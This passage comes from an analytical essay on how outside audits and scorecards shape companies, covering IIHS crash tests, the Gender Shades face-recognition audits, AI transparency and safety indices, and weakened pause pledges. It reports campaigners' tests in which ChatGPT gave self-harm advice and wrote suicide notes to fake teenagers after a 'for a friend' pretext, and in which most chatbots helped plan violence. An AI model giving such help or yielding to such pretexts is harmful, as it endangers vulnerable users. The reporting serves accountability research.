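Each maker is $10 million better off with the new frame, whatever its rival does, so both add it. Both end up $10 million poorer than before the test, so neither had any reason to ask for a test. But if the new frame cost $25 million, more than the profit at stake, neither maker would add it.

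### The insurers' crash test

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has published crash ratings since 1995. American car insurers fund it, and they save money when fewer people are hurt. By 2012 nearly all new cars did well in its original frontal test. Automotive Fleet's *Acura TL Volvo S60 Draw Top Ratings in New IIHS Frontal Crash* quotes the institute's Adrian Lund, who said most makers designed their cars to ace that test and the government's. But in nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats, only a front corner of the car hit something.

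The institute therefore added a *small-overlap* test, which no law required. Only the driver's-side quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour, so the impact misses most of the structure that normally absorbs it. Insurance Journal (2012) listed the first results, for 11 luxury and near-luxury cars. The Acura TL and Volvo S60 earned the top rating of "good", and one car was "acceptable". Four were "marginal" and four were "poor", including the Mercedes C-Class and the Audi A4.

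Some buyers responded at once. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012) reported that S60 sales rose 41% from the week before the results to the week after. That overstates the increase because the week before had been slow, and compared with the last week of July, the rise was about 16%. The S60's share of all the Volvos these dealers sold is a better measure, and it rose from 31% in the two weeks before the results to 40% in the next two. The survey covers one brand for a month, and the institute ran it, but it suggests that a good result increased sales.

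Thirteen carmakers had redesigned models by late 2014. In *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*, Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues (2014) identified three approaches: reinforcing the passenger compartment, adding energy-absorbing parts to the fenders, and adding structures that catch the barrier and push the car sideways. In eight models that the institute crashed before and after the changes, the front of the car intruded 6 to 45 centimetres less into the compartment after the redesign. But in three cases the risk of injury went up, because the redesigned car moved differently in the crash and the maker had not adjusted the belts and airbags well enough.

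Thirteen companies strengthened the same corner of their cars within about two years. This is strong evidence that the small overlap crash test changed the cars, because it is hard to think of another reason for them all to do so. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that about 10% of the vehicles tested earned a good rating at the start, and that virtually all did by 2023.

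The evidence on deaths is weaker. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* found that drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The figure was 11% for acceptable cars and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% result was not statistically significant. The benefit in small-overlap crashes is probably larger, since federal records don't separate them from other frontal crashes. But the study adjusted for drivers' age and sex, not for how cautious they were, and cautious people may prefer cars with good ratings.

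IIHS (2026) estimates that five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024, assuming that without the tests the share of good-rated cars would never have risen. Carmakers would surely have made some safety improvements anyway, so the true figure is probably lower.

### Cars with one strong side

The institute first ran the small-overlap test only on the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver. In 2016 it crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger's side. All seven had good ratings for driver protection, but IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating for passenger protection. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The RAV4's structure came 13 inches further into the compartment on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and its door opened. In four of the seven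 SUVs, the passenger's side held up substantially worse than the driver's.

This is the standard example of fixing to the test, and a second check makes the diagnosis more convincing. The institute also ran its older test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V. Both did about as well as on the driver's side. Countries where people drive on the left run a similar test on the right side of the car, where their drivers sit, so makers who sell worldwide have a reason to strengthen both sides. Only the IIHS ran the small-overlap test, normally on the driver's side alone, and in that test the RAV4 was much weaker on the passenger's side.

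The institute had encouraged makers to strengthen the driver's side first if that helped them improve more models quickly. Strengthening the driver's side also protects more people than strengthening the passenger's side, because the passenger seat is often empty. Still, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

The institute introduced a passenger-side test in 2017. Automotive Fleet's *10 Cars Excel in IIHS Passenger-Side Crash Test* (2017) reports that 10 of the first 13 midsize cars earned the top score, and that the institute required at least an acceptable result for its highest 2018 award. Nearly every car now does well on both sides. In 2022, the institute added a dummy behind the driver to encourage the same progress in the back seat (IIHS, 2025). Companies tend to fix what is tested, so a tester can prompt further improvements by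 adding tests, provided it has the money to keep doing so. The IIHS received $600 million from insurers between 1999 and 2024.

### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known AI audit of this kind, tested software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is male or female. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which runs Face++. Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab. Timnit Gebru worked for Microsoft's research arm, so she was not an outsider to that company. The results are still credible because the paper explains how to repeat the test.

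Buolamwini and Gebru first needed a set of faces balanced by gender and skin type. In a benchmark the US government released in 2015, lighter-skinned men made up 59.4% of the people and darker-skinned women only 4.4%, so a product could mislabel every one of those women and still score above 95%. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for their high share of women in parliament and range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned the final skin-type labels on a six-point scale, which the auditors divided into lighter and darker halves. In the finished benchmark, 44.6% of the people were women and 46.4% had darker skin.

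For each group $S$, the error rate is

$$\text{err}(S) = \frac{\text{faces in } S \text{ that the software labels wrongly}}{\text{faces in } S \text{ that it labels at all}}.$$

The gap is the highest of these rates minus the lowest. IBM's software, for example, mislabelled about 94 of 271 darker-skinned women, or 34.7%, and about one of 385 lighter-skinned men, or 0.3%. The gap was therefore 34.4 percentage points. (Buolamwini and Gebru call the error rate one minus the "positive predictive value", which normally means something else, but their figures match this formula.)

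IBM's overall accuracy of 87.9% hid how unevenly its errors were distributed. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the benchmark but more than 60% of each of the three companies' errors. To check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments explained this, the auditors looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were good and members had a wide range of skin tones. Microsoft's software mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and made no errors on the other groups.

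The auditors borrowed a practice from computer security called *coordinated disclosure*, in which researchers tell a company about a flaw privately, give it a fixed time to respond and then publish. They sent the paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the companies' names removed. The New York Times named the companies 52 days later, on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the work at a conference on 24 February. The procedure lets a company respond to publication with a fix instead of a denial, and it can lower the risk of a legal threat. Until then, though, customers keep using the product without knowing about its flaw.

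### The same test fifteen months later

On 21 August 2018, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reran the benchmark on new versions of the three products. They also tested software from Amazon and from Kairos, a small American company, neither of which the original audit had named. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported the results the following January.

| Company | Days from private notice to new version | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
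|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 | 34.7% | 16.97% | 34.4 points | 16.71 points |
| Microsoft | 189 | 20.8% | 1.52% | 20.8 points | 1.52 points |
| Face++ | 190 | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | Not named | Unknown | 31.37% | Unknown | 31.37 points |
| Kairos | Not named | Unknown | 22.50% | Unknown | 22.50 points |

Errors fell mainly where the audit had criticized the products. They fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men, though the men's error rates were already too low to fall much. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions.

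The companies probably hadn't trained their software on the benchmark, because the auditors had not given it to them. But they could build a similar one from the published method. IBM built one and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, compared with the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, which left out the hard cases.

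A fix for one task may also leave related tasks unimproved. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. A false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, a much more serious harm than software getting someone's gender wrong. The fix also led IBM to collect faces from Flickr photographs, without their subjects' agreement, to make its training data more varied.

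### How much of the improvement the audit caused

The three companies might have improved without any audit, since face recognition was advancing quickly at the time. Subtracting the improvement at the unnamed companies should allow for that:

$$\text{effect of naming} = \text{fall in errors at named companies} - \text{fall in errors at unnamed companies}.$$

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by an average of about 22 points at the companies the audit named. The change at Amazon and Kairos, which it did not name, is unknown because nobody ran this test on their software in 2017. Kairos's error rate in 2018 was close to Microsoft's before the audit, so both unnamed companies may not have improved at all, or they may have started out much worse and improved.

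To have improved by 22 points, Amazon would have had to start with an error rate of about 54% on darker-skinned women, which is worse than random guessing. That is unlikely, so naming probably had some effect. But a 10-point improvement by both Amazon and Kairos is also consistent with the published figures, and would make the effect of naming 12 points instead of 22.

The companies also differed in ways other than whether the first audit had named them. Buolamwini and Gebru had chosen large suppliers that offered a public demonstration. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because it was selling face recognition to police, and Kairos because its founder had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos may therefore have already improved because of that audit, in which case the comparison understates the audit's effect. With only three named companies and two unnamed ones, one unusually good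 or bad engineering team could change the result. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't say how fast the unnamed products improved, but they still conclude that naming worked much better than not naming. Buolamwini was also assessing the influence of her own work.

IBM's fast response is weak evidence that the audit prompted its fix. IBM released its new version the day before the conference presentation, but Ruchir Puri, a senior IBM engineer, told MIT's news office that his team had been working on it for eight or nine months. The work had therefore started well before the private notice. Puri said the new version was not specifically a response to the paper, though IBM had used the paper's questions to check it. The evidence is stronger for Microsoft, which released its new version six months after the notice and described retraining the software on more varied faces. Less is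 known about Face++, which said little about the audit in English. The audit probably sped up Microsoft's fix and influenced IBM's, which was already under way.

A future audit could answer the question better without hiding results from the public for long. The auditors would test six companies on the same day, name three of them, chosen at random, immediately, and name the other three some months later. Retesting all six just before the second announcement would show whether the named companies had changed more than the unnamed ones.

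### The halt to police sales

Better software did not satisfy everyone who had cited the audit, because recognising all faces equally well also makes surveillance more effective. Gender Shades was cited by Amazon shareholders who wanted the company to stop selling face recognition to police, and by Kamala Harris, then a senator, in letters to federal agencies. In April 2019, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to sell the technology to a California police force because software trained mostly on white men would lead officers to stop innocent women and members of minorities too often. His argument was close to the audit's, and he made it a year before the protests of 2020. In May 2019, San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition.

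On 25 May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, and protests spread across the country. On 8 June IBM announced it was leaving the general face-recognition business. Two days later, Amazon suspended police use of its face-recognition software for a year. The next day, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress passed a law on it.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), which Raji co-wrote, credits outside audits with these moratoria but cites only one news article as evidence. The protests fit the timing better as an explanation. Gender Shades had been public for 28 months and the re-audit for 17, but all three companies acted within three weeks of Floyd's death and within four days of one another. It is hard to see why Amazon would have changed its position that week without the protests.

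The protests explain less well why the companies gave up face recognition in particular, since Amazon and Microsoft went on selling cloud computing to police forces. Face recognition was the product that outsiders had already linked, with numbers, to unequal treatment of Black people, and IBM's letter to Congress called for audits of bias in software that police use. The companies probably chose face recognition because of several years of tests and campaigning, and acted when they did because of the protests.

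Amazon also gave up little, because it had few known police customers, and specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI kept selling. Megvii, whose errors on darker-skinned women fell furthest, made no such promise. The US government had blacklisted it in October 2019, accusing it of helping to repress the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang through surveillance.

The three policies have since diverged. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021, but the pause applies only when police compare faces in criminal investigations. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use the same Amazon product to search images and video, and Amazon said this did not break its promise. In 2023 IBM signed a contract to build the British government a biometric system that includes face matching for police. IBM said this was not the general-purpose product it had given up.

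Microsoft went further than it had promised. In June 2022 it announced that it would withdraw the feature Gender Shades had tested, along with software that supposedly read emotions. By May 2024 Congress had still not passed the law Microsoft was waiting for. That month the company extended its ban to OpenAI's models, changing the terms of the service through which it sells them so that American police may not use them for face recognition.

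### Repeat audits of generative AI

No published study appears to have retested chatbots after a public audit, as Raji and Buolamwini did with face software. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that most outside audits are still one-off, although researchers have long recommended repeating them. Without a second test, an auditor can't tell whether the company fixed anything.

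Even an auditor who retests a product may misread the result, because products also change for reasons unrelated to the audit. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models how much to invest in start-ups, keeping the pitch the same but varying the founder's name and university. In September 2025, four models all favoured founders from elite universities. A year later, their providers had retired two of them and removed a third from the service Facchini was using. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for elite founders had shrunk by about a fifth. If a newspaper had named that model in the meantime, an auditor could easily have mistaken the drop for a response to the publicity.

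The preference appeared in all 16 of Facchini's test runs and persisted in replacement models, though to a different degree. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model, and they missed their own deadlines in both cases that Facchini could check. A named result may therefore go out of date before customers can act on it. Unlike a 2012 Volvo already on the road, a rented model with a good score may change or disappear after a company has built on it.

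The car institute tests new models as they appear, and *Longitudinal Monitoring* describes a system that does something similar for AI. It repeatedly asks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek about the same social and political topics and records which topics they refuse to discuss. Repeated measurements like these would show how much each product normally varies and supply the earlier figures that were missing for Amazon and Kairos.

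## Repeated scorecards of AI companies

A *scorecard* is a published comparison that grades several companies on the same criteria, usually more than once. It mostly grades conduct, whereas crash tests and face-recognition audits measure products that outsiders can buy or try for themselves. For example, a scorecard may grade whether a company says what data it trained on, lets outsiders test a model before release, or protects staff who report a danger. Much of this happens inside the company, so the graders ask companies to take part.

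When scorecards are repeated, a company can't simply wait for one bad headline to pass, and outsiders can notice when the company stops publishing something or drops a promise. But outsiders can only measure change if the criteria stay the same, and the people who run scorecards keep improving them.

### How the transparency index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes from researchers at Stanford and other American universities. A *foundation model* is a large model that people can build many different products on. The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and a company's score is its number of yes answers. For instance, does the developer disclose how much computing power the final training run used? Does it publish a policy to protect whistleblowers? In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the data, labour and computing that go into a model, 30 cover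 the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and the effects of that use.

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies. Seven answered the index's questions in writing. The researchers chose six others that had not answered, including Anthropic and xAI, and searched public documents for the answers with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each answer independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion.

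Each company then received its draft score and had a week to respond. For example, a company that had lost a point for keeping its computing power secret could gain the point by publishing the figure. On average, companies corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

The index is therefore meant to change what it measures, but it also rewards companies for the staff time they put into it. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Some of that gap arose because companies can reveal things outsiders couldn't find, and some because secretive companies are less likely to write a report. On six indicators where the evidence has to be public anyway, such as terms of use, the averages were much closer, at 4.6 and 3.5 points.

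### Three editions and two changes of method

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The researchers changed their method in 2024 and again in 2025, so the scores don't by themselves show that the industry became more open and then less so.

The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index used only public information. The 2024 edition kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, which the index then published. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which explains much of the rise in scores. This is the best evidence that the index changed what companies do, because these reports would not exist without it. Some of the new information was trivial, as when companies gained points by clarifying that they had not used human labour to create training data, but several companies also revealed for the first time how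 much computing power they had used.

In 2025 the researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, revised 36 and added 55 new ones. Many became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
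| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |

The average score of the nine companies in the table fell 6 points, from 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025, while the published average fell 17. Most of the fall in the published average came from changes in which companies the index covered. Five companies that had averaged about 63 left, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged about 22, joined. The stricter questions account for an unknown part of the 6-point fall.

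Some of the decline is real. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. AI21 Labs stopped publishing how much computing power and energy it used for training, which it had revealed in 2024. Meta, whose score fell by 29 points, published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. The index could prompt a company to disclose information without being able to make it do so again for its next model.

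Mistral's fall of 37 points is harder to interpret. In 2024 the researchers scored a model that anyone could download, and in 2025 they scored one that Mistral kept closed. The lower score reflects this real change in how the company releases its main model, but also the fact that Mistral didn't write its own report the second time.

Companies have become less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company that refused said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

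The 2025 edition still had some effect. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration to protect their models from theft, and an earlier study found that by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues attribute some of these disclosures to the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the index gave companies that had already made the promise a reason to explain what they were doing about it.

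### Why the big developers cluster in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46 in 2025. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that it coordinates their answers. The researchers suggest the scores are similar because large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

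That is plausible, but DeepSeek scored 32 without belonging to the forum or writing a report, so a company can score in this range without trying to avoid embarrassment. A simpler explanation is that these companies have similar secrets. Google argued that figures on computing power would help competitors work out its methods, and copyright lawsuits give every large developer a reason to say little about its data. IBM showed that a company can satisfy all 34 indicators on data, labour and computing. But it put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, so it had much less to lose by explaining how it built the model.

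The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, more than twice the average for those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Business customers take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own product, so they have more reason than ordinary users to ask where the data came from.

This explanation is weaker than the averages suggest. All four wrote their own reports, which raises scores. Amazon, at 39, scored no better than Google. In 2023 AI21 Labs and Amazon had two of the lowest scores in the index, although they were already selling to businesses. One company refused to take part in 2025 because it considered this sort of transparency inappropriate for firms that sell to other businesses. Business customers may reward openness, but each company's managers still seem to decide how open to be.

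In October 2023, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes its training data along with its models, objected that the index rewarded corporate paperwork that had little to do with openness. The index had ranked Meta's Llama 2 first with 54 points, although Meta kept its training data secret. BLOOMZ, a model from an open research project that had published its data and code, got 53.

The index distinguishes *openness*, whether people can download a model, from *transparency*, whether they can find out about it. This answers part of the criticism, since a downloadable model can still come with no explanation of how it was made. But each indicator counts for one point, whether it concerns the terms of use or the results of a risk evaluation. A company can therefore raise its score by making the easier disclosures, which is another way of tailoring its work to the test. In 2025 almost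 every answer from IBM followed the format of the researchers' sample answers. This is mostly good for a disclosure index, because standard answers are easier to compare, but it makes IBM's score of 95 partly a measure of how well it followed instructions.

### The safety index

The Future of Life Institute asks experts to judge quality instead of counting disclosures. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. *Existential safety* means preparing for systems so capable that people could lose control of them. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey.

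Seven outside experts then read the evidence. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, who advises the United Nations. Each gave letter grades in the categories they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each category, then averaged the six category scores. On this scale a C+ starts at 2.3 and an A at 4.0. The earlier scores come from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

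| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | No |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | No |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | No |
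| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering gives the experts more evidence and earns credit on one indicator, but careful companies may also be more willing to answer. xAI had answered before and stopped in 2026, when its score fell by almost half. The experts had other reasons to mark it down, including reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to produce sexual images of children on a large scale.

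Small changes in these grades mean very little. Suppose five experts grade a category and one of them lowers a company's grade by one step, about 0.3 points. The company's overall score, averaged across six categories, falls by $0.3 / (5 \times 6) = 0.01$. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C was a change of 0.03, equal to three such decisions. The panel had also gained a member since December, and the assessment had gained two indicators. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't check how much they disagreed.

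### A campaign group as grader

The institute wants binding limits on AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the institute's experts share its fears about advanced systems. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), a press release for the previous edition, complained that American AI companies were less regulated than restaurants. The institute also promotes an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed it.

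That indicator should not be in the index, but it can't change the scores much. It and the indicator for answering the survey are two of the ten indicators in one of six categories. With equal weights, full marks on both would add less than 0.15 to a company's overall score, while the overall scores of Anthropic and Mistral differ by 2.33.

The experts' views probably matter more in the existential safety category, where six of the nine companies failed and none did better than a D+. Leaving this category out would raise most of the scores, but based on the published letter grades, the top four and the bottom three would stay in the same order. The ranking also resembles that of the transparency index, which is a count of disclosures and has no grade for existential safety. For the eight companies in both, the rank correlation is about 0.79, where 1 would be an identical order. The ranking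 is therefore more trustworthy than the grades, which depend on how much safety the experts think is enough.

Both indices could be wrong in the same way, because both rely heavily on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't always tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are true. For instance, it left out spending on security against model theft because companies rarely disclose it.

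Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users choose their own safeguards. This objection is fair for some indicators, since a company can hardly stop customers from removing a safeguard once they have the model on their own computers. But an open developer can publish a safety framework or a whistleblower policy as easily as a closed one. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

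### The weakened pledges to pause

The most important finding in the July 2026 edition was that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had each weakened or abandoned its own pledge to pause if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced this with a promise to consider a pause that depends partly on competitors. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions. The Future of Life Institute says that Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta has also retreated from its own.

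Anthropic's defence is that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. This argument has some merit, and a promise that a company would break under pressure offers little assurance. But if every leading developer promises to stop only when the others do, each can wait for someone else to go first. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a coordinated pause, provided that well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, also stopped under terms that everyone could verify. Neither company defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

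The scorecard recorded this retreat but did not prevent it. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in December to B- in July, and its overall score fell by only 0.01. The experts had credited the new policy for its detail and its provision for outside reviews. Because a grade averages good and bad features, a company can drop its most demanding promise and regain the lost points with better documentation. A separate list of broken or weakened promises, not averaged into a grade, would make it harder to offset them this way.

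### Grades or legal deadlines?

By July 2026, five of the nine companies had published safety frameworks: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The institute had been grading such frameworks since 2024, but legal deadlines were also approaching. California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework since January 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and fines are possible from August 2026.

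The law is a better explanation than the grades for which companies have frameworks. The Future of Life Institute graded all nine companies on the same criteria, but the five with frameworks are all American, and the three Chinese companies had none. Neither explanation fits Mistral well. It is based in the EU, signed the Code of Practice and had promised in Seoul to publish a framework, but the institute found none.

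The content of the frameworks also suggests that the law influenced them. When Google revised its framework, it added the risk that a model could harmfully manipulate people. Wan and colleagues connect this addition to the Code of Practice, which includes the same risk. But the Seoul pledge came before either law and covered much the same documents, so some of these frameworks would probably exist without a legal deadline.

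The publication of whistleblower policies is better evidence that the safety index influences companies. In the July 2025 edition, the institute criticised companies for keeping these policies secret. Only OpenAI had published its full policy at the time, and Anthropic has since done the same. Anthropic's change came after the criticism and matched it, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't require companies to publish their full policies. However, a separate group that supports AI whistleblowers was campaigning for the same change, and seven of the nine companies had still not published their full policies.

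Future editions of the transparency index could more clearly separate its influence from that of EU law, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data but not what a model cost to build. If companies start to satisfy the indicators on data but still don't disclose costs, the law is the likelier cause. If both improve, the index or something else is also having an effect. In 2025, companies satisfied only 15% of the indicators on the properties of their data, and only IBM and Writer disclosed costs.

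### Who acts on the scores

Volvo dealers could count the customers who came in after a good crash test, but nobody has published anything similar for an AI scorecard.

Business customers are the most promising audience for the scorecards. IBM evidently expects some buyers to care, since it advertises its models as suitable for companies worried about pirated data or biased answers. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), written for corporate technology buyers, presented the grades as a question about suppliers but warned that they don't certify how safely a particular model performs. This coverage shows only that buyers have heard of the grades. OpenAI became the world's most valuable private company with a transparency score of 35 points. The Pentagon, a very large customer, moved against Anthropic, which had the best safety grade, because the company insisted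 on limits to military use.

Investors have asked for some of the same information through shareholder resolutions. In 2024, proposals for a report on the company's use of AI won 37.5% of the vote at Apple and 43.3% at Netflix. Both votes were high for proposals that management opposed, but neither company is a frontier developer. Resolutions at Meta and Alphabet that year, on misinformation from generative AI, got only about a sixth of the votes. The founders of both companies hold special shares that give them control, so other investors can't outvote them, though a resolution can still embarrass them. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies at the time and had no public shareholders to file a resolution.

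Selling shares is unlikely to work better than it did against weapons makers, since an AI developer can hardly drop its models.

Car insurers pay for crash tests, but some insurers have tried to avoid covering AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from their policies. Since January 2026, a standard set of American liability forms has included optional exclusions for generative AI. These exclusions apply no matter which developer made the model, so they give developers no reason to improve. A discount for customers who use a higher-graded model would give developers a reason, but there is no public evidence that any insurer bases a discount on either index.

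Lawmakers have made more use of the scores. Wan and colleagues write that major policy efforts drew on the first transparency index, including the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress. The bill did not become law. The claim about the AI Act comes from the index's creators. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, was also among the independent experts who wrote the EU Code. His role makes it more credible that the index influenced European policy, but it also means that the people who grade the companies are not entirely separate from those who write the rules.

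The scores may also affect arguments inside the companies. Some developers set up internal procedures to prepare their transparency reports in 2024, so staff had to find out what the company knew and ask whether it could publish it. Tegmark told Axios that the safety survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and cited the growing number of companies that answer it. He has an obvious interest in believing this, and answering a survey takes little effort. His claim would be easier to assess if a company named a practice it had changed because of a survey question.

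## Chatbot and image-abuse evidence in the hands of courts, regulators and lawmakers

Since 2024, courts, regulators and lawmakers have acted on two kinds of harm from generative AI. Chatbots have allegedly encouraged distressed users, many of them teenagers, to hurt themselves, and image tools have made sexual pictures of children and of adults who did not consent. Outside evidence appeared in both disputes alongside lawsuits, official threats and heavy press coverage, so its effect on developers is hard to judge without knowing which came first.

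### Tests with imaginary teenagers

In July 2025 researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened three ChatGPT accounts posing as 13-year-olds. One was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight and one wanted to impress his friends with drink and drugs. The group's *Fake Friend* (2025) reports that ChatGPT gave advice on self-harm within two minutes and wrote suicide notes within 72 minutes. When ChatGPT refused a request, the researchers could get an answer by saying the information was for a friend or a presentation.

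The report's best-known figure, 53%, comes from a separate test. The researchers sent the 60 prompts from those conversations 20 times each through OpenAI's API, the interface that software developers use, and judged 638 of the 1,200 responses harmful. An API request carries no registered age, so this figure describes the model and not how ChatGPT treats a child's account. The effective sample is also smaller than 1,200, because repeated answers to the same prompt aren't fully independent. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way if all the responses were independent, and about 13 points if the 20 answers to each prompt were all alike. Like any set of hard prompts, these can't show how often real users come to harm.

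Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of the conversations, according to PBS News. TRT World reported that OpenAI did not directly address the findings but said it was working on better ways to detect distress. The day after the report came out, OpenAI replaced the tested model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default. OpenAI had planned that launch for months, so the report can't have caused it.

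In their next chatbot test, the campaigners and CNN compared ten products. In November and December 2025, the testers posed as disturbed teenagers planning violence in 18 scenarios, half set in the United States and half in Ireland. ASIS International reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI mostly refused, and Claude discouraged the supposed attacker in 76% of its responses.

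Gizmodo thought the study was limited in scope and statistical rigour, and 18 scenarios are too few to rank products with similar scores. But the gap between Meta AI and Claude is far too large to be due to chance. The gap also weakens any claim that the safeguard is impossible to build, which a test of ChatGPT alone could not have done.

Meta told CNN it had applied a fix, according to The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel*. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot, and Google and OpenAI said they were now using newer models. Outsiders would have to rerun the same scenarios to check these claims.

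Checking again after a company responds can reveal that a problem remains. In December 2024, reporters alerted Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, to chatbots on its site that impersonated real school shooters. The company deleted the ones the reporters had listed as examples. Futurism's *Character.AI Still Hasn't Fixed Its School Shooter Problem We Identified in 2024* describes finding more in 2026 with a quick keyword search.

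### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

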